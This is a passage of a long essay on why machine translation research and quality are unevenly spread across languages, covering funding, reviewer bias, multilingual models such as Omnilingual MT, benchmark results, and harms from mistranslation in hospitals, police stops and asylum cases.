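Comparing rich countries helps to separate the effect of official support from that of wealth. Finnish, North Saami, South Saami and Inari Saami, which has only a few hundred speakers, have far more models than expected from their numbers of speakers. The United States and Australia are also rich, but clusters of languages in California and Queensland have no models. Occhini and colleagues credit the EU's support for minority languages, but that can't be the whole explanation, because many Saami tools come from a long-running programme at the University of Tromsø in Norway, which is outside the EU. National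 support may matter at least as much.

Basque and Welsh also have far more resources than most languages of their size. Massoud and Ahmadi attribute this to dedicated work by institutions and the communities.

Occhini and colleagues tried to measure several of these influences at once. Starting from a long list of features, a program added and removed predictors one at a time to find the set that best predicted the number of models for each language. The analysis allowed for differences between countries, language families and regions of the world. Of the eight predictors it selected, four were statistically significant:

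| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A Bible translation exists | 3.29 | 0.36 |
| Number of speakers | 1.69 | 0.15 |
| Amount of speech data in the XEUS collection | 1.23 | 0.15 |
| Amount of parallel text in Opus | 0.97 | 0.20 |

The coefficients don't show which predictor matters most, because a Bible translation either exists or doesn't, while the other predictors are amounts. Choosing and testing the predictors on the same data also makes them look more certain than they are. The number of speakers is still a clear predictor alongside the others, so it would be wrong to say developers ignore it.

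A Bible translation could matter directly, because it gives developers a long text that already exists in hundreds of other languages. Blasi and colleagues found that speech synthesis covered more than 630 languages, far more than any other technology they examined, thanks to a single project that used recordings of the New Testament. Part of the correlation may therefore come from a few models trained on Bible text in hundreds of languages, rather than from separate work on each language.

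But a Bible translation may also indicate that a language had many speakers or an established spelling. Missionaries were more likely to finish translations for such languages, and either trait could attract developers later.

In a separate analysis, Occhini and colleagues combined the features into two broad scores, one mainly reflecting internet use, education and human development, and the other mainly reflecting digital resources such as web text, Wikipedia activity and datasets. Both scores predicted the number of models, with similar coefficients (0.215 and 0.229). This suggests that living conditions matter even among languages with similar digital resources. The second result is partly circular, though, because the score includes the number of datasets on Hugging Face, and the same developers often upload both datasets and models.

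Some research effort follows none of these factors. Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English have many models considering that they have no native speakers, probably because scholars value them and their texts are out of copyright. In May 2013, Microsoft's translator added Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*. According to Occhini and colleagues, Somali, Cantonese and Igbo, each with tens of millions of speakers, had no translation system at the time.

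### Who pays, and where the researchers work

Military and intelligence agencies have paid for research on languages they want to read. Lupaşcu and colleagues call Arabic the clearest documented case, because the United States funded large projects on Arabic and its dialects after the attacks of September 2001. One was GALE, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which began in 2005 and covered translation from Arabic and Chinese into English. A successor programme on the same two languages was still running in 2013.

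This fits the 2013 count by Lopez and Post, in which Chinese to English and Arabic to English were the two most-studied directions and neither reverse direction made the list. An intelligence analyst in Washington needs to read Chinese but doesn't need to write it. The count can't show how much research the funding added, because it doesn't record who paid for each paper and Chinese would have attracted plenty of research anyway.

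Lupaşcu and colleagues give Ukrainian as a newer example. They say it got limited attention before Russia's invasion in February 2022, and that the war then brought Western funding and interest it might not otherwise have had. This interest grew without any increase in the number of Ukrainian speakers.

Funding for African languages is more varied. Belay and colleagues found that 412 of the 1,902 papers they examined named a funder. The US National Science Foundation appeared in 52, Google in 47 and South Africa's National Research Foundation in 42. The Lacuna Fund, set up by the Rockefeller Foundation, Google's charitable arm and a Canadian development agency, appeared in 25. American military and intelligence research agencies appeared in at most 23. Most of the leading funders are outside Africa, and so are most of the universities and companies that contributed the most papers, though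 the University of Pretoria contributed more than any other, with 53.

South Africa is unusual in having a large national funder, and its languages have comparatively many papers for their number of speakers. The six South African languages in Belay and colleagues' table together have about 2.4 papers per million speakers, compared with 0.8 for the four Nigerian ones. Leaving out Nigerian Pidgin, which has very few papers, narrows the gap to about two to one. Nigeria's federal government is named as a supporter in only two papers.

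South Africa is also richer than Nigeria, so this comparison doesn't separate public funding from wealth. Amharic is more informative because it has more papers per speaker than Zulu or Yoruba, although Ethiopia is one of the poorer countries in Africa. Amharic has long been the working language of Ethiopia's government, and Ethiopian universities contribute much of the research. Addis Ababa University appears on 27 papers and Bahir Dar University on 22.

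Tibetan is an even clearer case of research that depends on one state. *Towards the Roof of the World* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 140 English-language papers on Tibetan from 2004 to September 2026. Tibetan has some seven million speakers, so that is about 20 papers per million, though only seven of the papers deal with translation. Of the 140 papers, 122 had a first author working in China, and Cao and colleagues connect China's lead with sustained public funding. Most of the other 18 are about old or classical Tibetan, including Buddhist texts.

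A well-funded language doesn't necessarily get the research its speakers would choose. Cao and colleagues found no study of what Tibetan speakers need, but did find papers on mining social media to monitor public opinion. The funder's interests evidently influence the topics of papers as well as their number.

Where researchers work also affects whether a count finds their papers. Of the 122 papers led from China, 97 are outside the ACL Anthology, compared with 6 of the 18 led from elsewhere. Belay and colleagues describe a similar problem in Africa, where many institutions reward journal articles more than the conference papers that make up most of the Anthology. Blasi and colleagues used the Anthology for their GDP comparison, so part of the apparent effect of wealth may arise because the Anthology leaves out papers by researchers in poorer countries.

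### Citations and reviewers

Studying more languages takes more work, but it doesn't seem to bring more citations. Blasi and colleagues ranked each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same year and venue. They compared two statistical models, only one of which included an overall effect of the number of languages. The models' predictive scores differed by 0.9, with a standard error of 0.6.

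This evidence is weaker than it looks. Both models already allowed the number of languages to affect citations differently in each research area, so a benefit that appeared in most areas might not have shown up in the comparison. The test also counts only how many languages a paper covers, not which ones, so it can't show whether researchers lose citations by studying Bengali instead of German.

*Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) examined 15,645 peer reviews of 7,906 papers from six recent rounds of reviewing for language-processing conferences. It defined bias as criticism or praise based on the choice of language rather than on what the paper set out to do. Requesting English tests for a study of Korean grammar would count as bias, but requesting them for a paper that claimed its method worked for all languages would not.

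At least three specialists labelled each of 529 extracts from reviews. The team then tested six language models against those labels, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an average F1 score of 0.87. They used it to label the full set.

| What the paper studied | Reviews | Reviews with bias | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 0.4% | 43 | 2 |
| One language other than English | 676 | 14.8% | 71 | 31 |
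| Several named languages | 1,913 | 4.2% | 51 | 31 |
| "Multilingual", languages not named | 595 | 0.3% | 1 | 1 |

The 14.8% includes unearned praise, such as welcoming a paper only because it covers a neglected language. The rate of negative bias alone is 10.5% for papers on one language other than English and about 0.35% for papers on English, still a thirtyfold difference.

In the extracts that specialists had labelled as negatively biased, 62% of the comments were demands for proof that a method worked in other languages when the paper had never claimed it did. In another 16% reviewers dismissed the work's impact, in 12% they questioned the choice of language, and in 9% they treated English as the standard the work had to meet. A reviewer can't reasonably ask why a paper on English wasn't tested on English, so the definition of bias makes some of the difference unavoidable. But reviewers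 could make the most common complaint about a paper on English too.

Reviewers make more of these comments about datasets than about new methods, and papers on other languages may include more datasets. This can't explain most of the gap, because even among dataset papers only about 3% of reviews showed bias of either kind. Most of the reviews were of accepted papers, so the true rate is higher if biased reviews lead to rejections.

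These results help explain why so many researchers choose English, but not why they choose German over Bengali. Reviewers showed bias in 7 of 36 reviews of papers on German, all of it negative, and in 6 of 24 reviews of papers on Bengali, half of it positive. The numbers are too small to rank the two languages, but they don't suggest that reviewers treat papers on German more favorably. Translation papers involve at least two languages, so the 4.2% rate is probably closer to what their authors face.

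### Organised effort

Research on African languages grew sharply after 2019, about when Masakhane began. Masakhane is a network of researchers, many of them African, who build datasets and translation systems. Ranathunga and colleagues report that it covered more than 38 African languages within about two years. They also found that search results for Swahili and Hausa rose steeply after 2018. By 2024, Belay and colleagues counted 287 papers on African languages by 1,103 authors, compared with 21 papers by 78 authors in 2006.

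At the same time, new multilingual models made it possible to get useful results with less data, and Belay and colleagues credit these models as well as the grassroots groups. The number of organisations supporting the research rose from 39 in 2019 to 165 in 2024. The whole field was also growing, and submissions to its main conference rose from under 1,000 in 2010 to more than 3,500 in 2020.

Tibetan is a rough comparison, because research on it grew over the same years without a movement like Masakhane. Cao and colleagues found 22 papers from 2004 to 2017 and 118 since. Some of the African growth would therefore probably have happened without Masakhane. It seems less likely that so many languages would have gained translation data so quickly, because somebody had to find speakers of each one, and Masakhane organised that search.

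Blasi and colleagues describe a similar success in research on word endings. The UniMorph project brought together specialists who each contributed small, carefully checked datasets in return for authorship, and this research now covers more than 140 languages. Blasi and colleagues doubted that the approach would work as well for translation, which needs more data and computing power. Masakhane shows that volunteers can at least get translation research started, though much of the later work has depended on outside money.

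### Testing general methods on well-supplied languages

Many researchers who study German do so because it is convenient for testing new methods, not because they want to improve German translation. Dozens of earlier systems have scores on the same test set, so a researcher can quickly see whether a new one is better. German also has enough data for controlled experiments that would be impossible with Fon. To learn how well a method works with little data, a researcher can train it on 10 million German sentences, then on 1 million, then on 100,000, keeping everything else the same.

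Ranathunga and colleagues report that researchers developing methods for low-resource languages first used reduced collections of English, French and German, then moved to pairs such as English–Romanian and English–Urdu, and only later to more African and Asian languages. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found simulating low-resource languages common enough that papers on "low-resource" translation and other tasks had to be sorted by hand into those that studied such languages and those that only simulated them.

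This is a good reason to do some of the research on German. If the resulting methods help Bengali as much as German, counting studies by language exaggerates the neglect of languages like Bengali. But a reduced German dataset is still clean, consistently spelled and varied in subject. Low-resource languages often have only religious or government text, and they may also have several competing spellings or long words with many endings, so a method that works on the reduced German dataset can still fail on them.

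The argument also explains why researchers would use a few standard languages, but not why they would need to study the same ones so often. A 59th study of German adds little evidence that a method works across languages. Testing the method on Turkish or Tamil would add more, because they differ from English much more than German does. Researchers who test only on German can easily compare their results with earlier work, but they can't assume that the method works for other languages.

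## Does a language with less research get worse translation today?

In 2021, the languages with less research also had worse published translation systems. To compare quality, Blasi and colleagues gave each language a utility, the performance of its best published system as a fraction of the best performance attainable. For translation, this was the BLEU score divided by 70, the highest they had found, so a language whose best system scored 35 had a utility of 0.5. They combined the utilities into a coverage score,

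M = Σ d_l × u_l

where u_l is the utility of language l and d_l is its share of demand. M is 0 if nobody gets any use from the technology and 1 if it works perfectly for every language.

When every speaker counted equally, M was 0.25 for translation out of English and 0.27 for translation into it. When every language counted equally, it was only about 0.005. Most of that drop comes from languages with no published results, which count as zero. The results covered 101 of roughly 6,500 languages, so an average of 0.005 across all languages works out to an average of about 0.3 across those 101.

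Blasi and colleagues also scored translation between each language and all the others, weighting by number of speakers. Here are five of the scores, each next to the number of studies of that language in the tally.

| Language | Coverage score | Studies of translation to or from English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.356 | 58 |
| French | 0.309 | 29 |
| Mandarin | 0.232 | 20 |
| Bengali | 0.148 | 2 |
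| Burmese | 0.092 | 2 |

Languages with fewer studies get lower translation scores, but the scores fall much less steeply than the number of studies. German had 29 times as many studies as Bengali but 2.4 times the score.

### How they estimated the missing pairs

Most language pairs had no published results, so Blasi and colleagues estimated them. They treated each language as a point and linked two points if a result had been published for translation in that direction. Each link's value was the best utility reported. To estimate a missing direction, they multiplied the values along each possible route and took the highest product. A longer route, such as Catalan to Spanish to English to Chinese, could have the highest product if its links had higher values. If there was no route, the estimate was zero.

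No link can score above 1, so adding a step never raises the product. If Bengali to English scored 0.3, Bengali to Chinese through English, the usual pivot, couldn't score more than 0.3, however good the English–Chinese system was. The estimates also depended on direction. Greek appeared in only one study, and only as a source language, so the method could estimate translation from Greek but not into it.

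Some of the estimates were higher than the published scores. For German to French, the best published score was 37.3 BLEU and the estimate through English was 44.3, which is believable because researchers had worked much harder on the two English pairs. The estimate for English to Croatian is harder to believe, at 60.8 through Serbian against a published 42.2. The score of 70 that set the scale came from translation between Serbian and Croatian, so the method probably assumed that this step lost no quality. For English to Nepali, the estimate was 10.6 against a published 6.8, but the route went through Gujarati and then Hindi, and it's doubtful that three translations in a row would have beaten one.

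### What the 2021 scores can't show

BLEU is biased against heavily inflected languages, and the published scores also came from different test texts. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that a completely fair comparison would need the same test set, or equally representative ones, in every language. The best published score was 12.5 BLEU for English to Hindi and 42.2 for English to Croatian, although Hindi has many times as many speakers. Translation into Hindi was probably worse, but these scores can't show by how much.

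The ceiling of 70 is also misleading. Serbian and Croatian are so similar that much of a sentence can stay the same in translation. Between less similar languages, even a professional's translation would usually score well below 70, because two good translators rarely choose the same words. German's 0.356 therefore doesn't mean that German translation was about a third as good as it could be.

Comparing these scores with the number of studies is also partly circular, because the utility of a language pair was its best published score, and every extra study was another chance to raise it. The scores excluded systems that companies ran without publishing results, though Google Translate had offered Bengali for years. The 2021 figures are good evidence that published systems were worse for Bengali than for German, but weaker evidence about the quality of translation available to people in Dhaka.

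### One model for hundreds of languages

The strongest objection to counting studies is that researchers no longer build a separate system for each language. One paper on a model for 200 languages may improve Bengali translation more than ten papers on Bengali alone, yet a tally might count it once or leave it out.

Meta's No Language Left Behind, a model released in 2022 that translated between 200 languages, made this objection serious. Developers had assumed that quality would fall as they added languages to one model, but according to Alastruey and colleagues, No Language Left Behind showed that careful data collection and training could largely prevent this. The project also produced FLORES-200, which covers the same 200 languages and became the field's standard test set.

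Meta followed it in March 2026 with Omnilingual MT. Alastruey and colleagues continued Llama 3's training on Bible translations in about 1,600 languages, dictionary entries in about 1,000 and web pages in more than 2,000. They also made artificial parallel text by back-translation, in which a system translates existing text and the model learns to translate the result back.

To test so many languages, the researchers needed a text that existed in all of them, so they used the Gospel of John in 1,560 languages. Translators have finished the Gospels more often than any other part of the Bible, and John differs most from the other three. An automatic score alone wouldn't show whether the translations were useful, so the researchers also had people rate translations of other sentences from 1 to 5. They fitted a curve linking those ratings to the automatic score, then used it to predict how people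 would rate the translation of John from each language into English.

A predicted average score of 2.5 counted as "passable", which means roughly that the core meaning gets through in most sentences. No Language Left Behind reached this level for 221 languages, about 3% of the world's 7,000, and the main version of the newer Omnilingual MT reached it for 440, about 6%. But both models reached the "good" level of 3.5 for only about 130 languages.

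Even the figure of 440 may be too high. The model had trained on other parts of the Bible in many of these languages, so its training data already included much of the vocabulary and style of the test passages. It could do considerably worse on other kinds of text, such as a letter from a school.

### Understanding a language and writing it

Omnilingual MT can write about 1,200 languages, fewer than it can understand, as measured by translating the Gospel out of English. On the same test, older systems did little better than chance beyond about 300 to 400 languages. All of the models tended to answer in the wrong language, so the team ran a language-identification program on the output and adjusted most of the scores. They say that none of their automatic measures can show whether a sentence in one of the rarer languages is grammatical or natural, so output that scores better than chance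 may still be far from usable.

On everyday text, translation quality closely follows the amount of parallel text. Alastruey and colleagues built BOUQuET, a test set that now covers 275 languages. Its test portion has 854 sentences from eight kinds of text, including conversation, instructions and social media posts, according to *ReMova* (2026), a study of translation from English into Belarusian. The table gives chrF++ scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with a human translation, mainly by comparing sequences of letters. GPT-OSS 120B is an open general model that OpenAI released in 2025.

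| Parallel documents for the language | Omnilingual MT, into English | Omnilingual MT, out of English | GPT-OSS 120B, into English | GPT-OSS 120B, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 million | 65.1 | 60.7 | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| 1 million to 50 million | 53.5 | 45.8 | 49.9 | 43.7 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 38.7 | 30.8 | 33.6 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 27.6 | 18.8 | 25.4 | 16.0 |
| Under 1,000 | 21.6 | 12.6 | 24.3 | 13.4 |

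The columns for translation into English avoid the main faults of the 2021 comparison, because every language is tested on the same sentences and the output is always English. Scores in these columns still fall by about two-thirds from top to bottom. Scores for translation out of English are harder to compare between rows because the target languages differ.

Alastruey and colleagues divided the languages at 40,000 and 1 million documents because quality shifted at those points in the Gospel test.

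Human ratings show the same difference between understanding a language and writing it. Raters scored Omnilingual MT and the strongest open competitor in 57 translation directions, grouped here by whether each language had at least 1 million parallel documents.

| Direction | Omnilingual MT | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Between well-supplied languages | 4.03 | 3.45 |
| From poorly supplied into well-supplied | 3.26 | 2.69 |
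| From well-supplied into poorly supplied | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| Between poorly supplied languages | 2.96 | 2.66 |

Omnilingual MT improved most over older systems in translating into languages with few resources, where those systems were worst. It still scored about a point lower on these translations than on translations between well-resourced languages. In a few directions, including Spanish to Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico, most of its translations got the lowest possible rating.

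### The leading general models in late 2026

Those tests left out the strongest commercial models, which have improved a great deal since. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* tested several of them on FLORES-200 in November 2026, comparing a main group of 33 languages with 64 others with fewer resources. The scores below are averages for translation to and from English. Language models scored the translations from 0 to 100, using two methods.

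| System | Main languages, first method | Lower-resource languages, first method | Main languages, second method | Lower-resource languages, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 91.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 4 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 87.5 | 78.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 89.1 | 69.8 | 87.5 | 67.4 |
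| Volcano Translator | 86.2 | 52.1 | 84.4 | 52.2 |

For the three leading models, the gap between the groups has nearly closed. It is at most 1.4 points by the first method and 2 to 4 points by the second. This is the best evidence for the objection, because those 64 languages have had far less research than German.

But the gap remains large in cheaper systems. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, loses about 20 points on the lower-resource languages, and the commercial service Volcano Translator loses more than 30. The leading models got their scores by reasoning at length before answering, which takes more computing power. Speakers of the 64 languages need access to a good system to get the decent translation that almost any system gives a German speaker.

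The two groups together include about half the languages in FLORES-200, so the results don't cover the other half or the thousands of languages outside it. Tencent also tested on this year's general contest at the Conference on Machine Translation, but left out translation from English into Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi, three of the contest's smallest languages.

The two scoring methods agree less as the languages get rarer. For translation between Mandarin and five other languages and varieties used in China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1 by one method and 71.8 by the other. For the main languages paired with English, the two scores were 3.4 points apart. Without ratings from people who read Tibetan or Uyghur, there's no way to tell which method is more accurate.

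*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026), a separate test of understanding, also found that models did only modestly worse in languages with few resources. Five models read the same articles in different languages and answered the same questions about them in English. On the harder questions, the average overlap with a reference answer was 0.456 for articles in English, 0.395 for Portuguese, and about 0.38 across the 16 other languages.

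Models lost about 17% of their English score in the average language. They lost most of that even in Portuguese, which has plenty of text, and did only slightly worse in the other languages overall. They tended to lose more in languages with fewer resources (ρ = −0.594), though they lost less in Swahili than in Portuguese. The gap was about twice as large on human-written questions as on computer-generated ones, so the main figure may be too low. The experiment also tested only the easier half of translation, since the models never had to write anything in Swahili.

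### How much still depends on work on each language

A multilingual model still depends on work on particular languages, because somebody has to supply its text. Omnilingual MT's training data included separate collections for Indian languages, 46 African languages, 41 Creoles and 14 Indigenous languages of the Americas. Some of the data came from projects on a single language, such as Ligurian, or Zarma in Niger. Alastruey and colleagues also commissioned new translations, which eventually covered 108 languages that had very little data.

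Tencent's translation of lower-resource languages improved after it added more languages to its model. Its previous model, Hy-MT2, covered 38 languages and scored 67.8 on translating between English and the 64 lower-resource languages. The new model covers 102 languages and scored 92.7. The score on the main languages rose only from 92.1 to 94.8, so most of the 25-point gain probably came from adding languages rather than from general improvements.

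Translation quality depends on someone's effort, but companies can do that work without publishing a paper on each language, so the number of studies is a poor guide to which languages a system translates well.

Several populous languages haven't had enough of that effort. Alastruey and colleagues picked 20 languages on which their model did badly, including Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and tried to improve its results. They also picked five they considered moderately difficult: Burmese, Swahili, Oromo, Lingala and Tigrinya.

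| Model | Out of English, five moderately difficult languages | Out of English, 20 hard languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| After Omnilingual MT's general training | 43.0 | 24.1 |
| After further training on these 25 languages | 47.5 | 28.9 |

Judging by chrF++ scores, an ordinary small model was close to useless for writing Burmese or Swahili, and training on many languages at once made the largest difference. That supports the objection. The further training helped less, but it particularly helped the hard languages, raising their score by a fifth. For translation into English, showing the unchanged model similar example translations each time worked better, raising the score for the hard languages from 29.9 to 36.2. Both the further training and the examples required parallel text in each language.

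The leading models are much stronger than these and may now translate Yoruba and Burmese well. Tencent's averages don't show whether this is so, because they combine scores across languages. They also can't be used to compare a populous, little-studied language such as Bengali directly with a small, well-studied one such as Romanian.

### Where nobody has checked

Test sets and human ratings also depend on work on each language, and where they don't exist, translation could be good or bad without anyone knowing. Automatic judges don't solve this problem. Tencent compared its main scoring method with human ratings for Chinese and English and for eight translation directions from this year's contest, so the method's reliability for the 64 lower-resource languages is largely unknown.

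Such judges may be unreliable even for well-supplied languages. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples, across 109 languages, that most current systems get wrong. Each example comes with a correct translation and rules describing the mistakes to look for, written by one contributor and reviewed by another. In one example, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Several systems used a Czech word for female nurses, even though holding a men's record implies that the nurses are men.

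On a selection of 911 of the hardest examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best but followed all the rules only about 40% of the time. Google Translate did so no more than 4% of the time. These figures don't measure performance on ordinary sentences, since the contributors were looking for failures. The test also predates the newest models. More importantly, when six language models judged the translations without seeing the rules, all six scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations higher than the human ones. A model that fails to detect that the nurses are men, for example, will also fail to detect the mistake in the translation. Human raters who compared a sample preferred the human translations, even without seeing the rules.

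Tencent's judges could compare each output with a human translation, which should make them more reliable, but someone has to produce that translation for each language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) avoids this by having a model translate a text through other languages and back into the original language. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 out of 100 on sequences of well-supplied languages. A high score shows that the meaning was preserved, but not that speakers of the intermediate languages would find the translations natural.

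Human judgements of translation quality are also less reliable for low-resource languages. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared human and machine ratings across 70 language pairs and found that people agreed with one another much less on low-resource pairs. A few speakers' ratings may therefore not be enough to judge translation quality, since two speakers can rate the same translation quite differently.

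Subject matter is another gap. BOUQuET is far closer to daily life than the Gospel of John, but none of its eight kinds of text is specifically for medicine or schoolwork, which people in Timor-Leste often translate. It has 854 sentences, only about 100 for each kind. A model could do well on all eight kinds and still mistranslate the instructions on a packet of pills.

Effort to check translation is spread very unevenly across languages, though it doesn't always favour large ones. In the collection by Zouhar and colleagues, 354 examples involve German and 117 Bengali, a far smaller gap than in the 2021 tally. Telugu has 299, but Burmese has 5, and Swahili, Amharic and Malayalam have at most one each. Luxembourgish, with a few hundred thousand speakers, has 74, about twice as many as Marathi, Urdu, Gujarati and Burmese together. These numbers mostly reflect who volunteered; even Portuguese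 has only 2.

The organisers of this year's general translation contest chose Ladin and Northern Sámi, which have only tens of thousands of speakers each, and left out Bengali. They planned to have people evaluate every system entered, apart from obviously bad ones (WMT, 2026). The contest can therefore measure how well current systems write Ladin, but not how well they write Bengali, which they probably translate better.

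## What do speakers lose when translation is missing or unreliable?

Most of the measured evidence on harm from poor translation comes from hospitals in the United States, where more than 25 million people speak English less than "very well". Patients go home with written instructions about medicines, follow-up visits and warning signs. A professional translation often takes days, so some staff use Google Translate. In the studies below, raters judged how much harm an error could do, but the researchers did not follow patients to see whether harm occurred.

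### Hospital instructions

*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) tested Google Translate on 20 common instructions by asking bilingual volunteers to explain the translations in English. The translations kept the meaning in 94% of cases for Spanish, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. Only two people judged the Armenian, so the true figure could be from about 38% to 71%, but even 71% is far below the Spanish result.

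One Armenian translation of instructions for treating pain had "anti-tank missile" in place of "ibuprofen", which nobody would follow. A mistake in Chinese was more dangerous. The English instruction was for a patient whose level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high to stop taking it until a doctor had reviewed the results. The Chinese translation had "soybean" in place of "Coumadin". A patient who gave up soybeans and kept taking the tablets could bleed badly.

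The first general language models didn't make translation reliable for every language. In *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation*, Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) found that 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations into Haitian Creole had clinically significant errors, compared with 23.3% of Google Translate's and 8.3% of professional translations. In Spanish and Portuguese, both tools did about as well as the professionals.

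*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) tested a dedicated Microsoft system on 34 sets of instructions from a Seattle children's hospital, divided into 148 sections. Professional translators scored the machine and human versions of each section without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they found an error that might delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

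| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole sets, machine | Whole sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The scorers were strict, since they found such errors in more than half of the professional Chinese sets. Their strictness can't explain the Somali result, though, because the professional Somali translations did well. The vendor had not enabled extra training on the hospital's own documents for Somali, but this probably made little difference to the comparison because the Spanish and Chinese translations also came from the basic system.

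Spoken translation has similar problems. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, took 14 passages from recordings of doctors talking to patients, including the "ums", and read them into Google Translate's voice mode in early 2026. Interpreters translated the same passages. Other translators translated both versions back into English, and a clinician judged which mistakes mattered medically. The second column gives the number of studies of each language in the 2021 tally.

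| Language | Translation studies | Clinically wrong, Google Translate | Clinically wrong, interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 11 | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 10 | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | not listed | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 15 | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 2 | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 2 | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

Swahili and Burmese, with 2 studies each, did much worse than Spanish and Vietnamese. Swahili has more speakers than Vietnamese, so a lack of speakers doesn't explain its result. Arabic fits the pattern less well, but it differs from Spanish by only three passages, which could easily be chance. The figures also include any mistakes in translating back into English, which may partly explain why the Amharic interpreter did so badly.

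### How much of this comes from neglect

A lack of research doesn't explain every translation error, and the strongest evidence comes from Bengali. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025), 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated translations into six languages on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o's Armenian translations averaged 2.4 for overall quality, against 3.6 for professional translations. Its Bengali translations averaged 3.6, against 3.5 for the professional ones, even though the tally contains no study of translation from English into Bengali. Its Chinese translations were generally rated below the professional ones, despite the large amount of research on Chinese.

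Russian is also well studied, but Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found that both ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate were less accurate in Russian than in Spanish or Chinese. The 2026 review *Beyond translation* attributes this to complexity rather than to how widely Russian is spoken.

Somali, Armenian and Haitian Creole have the worst results. All three have relatively little digital text, which is a likely cause, but the number of published studies is a poor guide to which patients face the most risk. These results may also be out of date for the strongest models. Brewster and colleagues used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and nobody seems to have published a comparable hospital test of the leading models of late 2026.

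American rules require a qualified person to review machine translations of medical documents when accuracy is essential. Where hospitals follow these rules, poor machine translations take up staff time instead of endangering patients. In the six-language study, professionals took an average of 7.1 minutes per text to correct GPT-4o's output, while translating from scratch took 16.8 minutes, and the corrected versions were usually as good or better. For Armenian, correcting took 11.2 minutes and translating from scratch took 13.0, a saving of less than two minutes.

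Correcting the Somali machine translation took only 3.9 minutes, which is surprising given how poor it was. Raters found the corrected version less accurate and less fluent than the professional translations, so the people correcting it may have left mistakes in.

### Police stops and asylum claims

The legal evidence comes from individual cases, several of which involve well-studied languages. In 2017 a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish speaker for permission to search a car. The Spanish translation was closer to "Can I look for the car?" A federal court excluded the drugs the trooper found because the driver hadn't clearly consented. In 2021 a Pennsylvania appeals court upheld a similar ruling about a trooper who didn't use the professionally translated consent forms in the patrol car.

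An Arabic speaker suffered more directly when Facebook translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested the man, a Palestinian construction worker, and questioned him for several hours. Reports at the time said that no Arabic-speaking officer had checked the post. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) describes all three cases. It is the blog of an interpreter, who has an interest in the subject, but two of the cases rest on court rulings. Research on Spanish or Arabic might have made these errors rarer, but asking someone who knew the language would have caught them.

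In the best-known asylum case, an Afghan woman's written application didn't match her interview. Machine translation had changed "I" to "we", and a judge rejected her claim, according to a translator interviewed for PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023). The translator said the language was Dari, but Rest of World, a news site that investigated the case, said it was Pashto. Both accounts rely on Respond Crisis Translation, a translators' group that refuses to use machine translation.

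Nobody knows how common such cases are, and American agencies say little about how they use these tools. According to the Taipei Times (2023), one translator said that 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on had problems with machine translation. But translators who specialise in repairing failed claims will see an unusual number of bad translations. Spanish speakers have also lost claims this way. Futurism describes an applicant who was denied asylum after a translation tool rendered "mi jefe", her colloquial term for her father, as her "boss".

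Human interpreters make similar mistakes. A Somali man told British officials that he had driven for the Ministry of Internal Security. The official transcript gave this as "Ministry of Information" in one answer, and the interpreter said "Ministry of International Security" in another. A judge found his account inconsistent and dismissed his appeal. A second judge set that decision aside in the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-003090* (2026), after a certified translation of the recording showed the error.

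A recording and someone who could check it protected the Somali man. Checking also mattered in two other British cases from 2026. In the first, a witness wrote a letter in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and asked his daughter to compare the versions. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, reports that the government's lawyer didn't argue that the letter deserved less weight because of this. In the second, reported in Solicitors Journal's *KS v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a Turkish national of Kurdish ethnicity couldn't check the English version of his statement. The judge couldn't find out whether an interpreter or an online tool had translated it. The court's interpreter read it to him, and he made one change.

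Having no translation can be worse than having an imperfect one. According to the ACLU of Florida, judges in the United States have ordered asylum seekers back to the countries they fled because the applicants couldn't complete the application in English, even where no language help was available. An imperfect translation would at least have let them file a claim that they could correct.

### Emergencies

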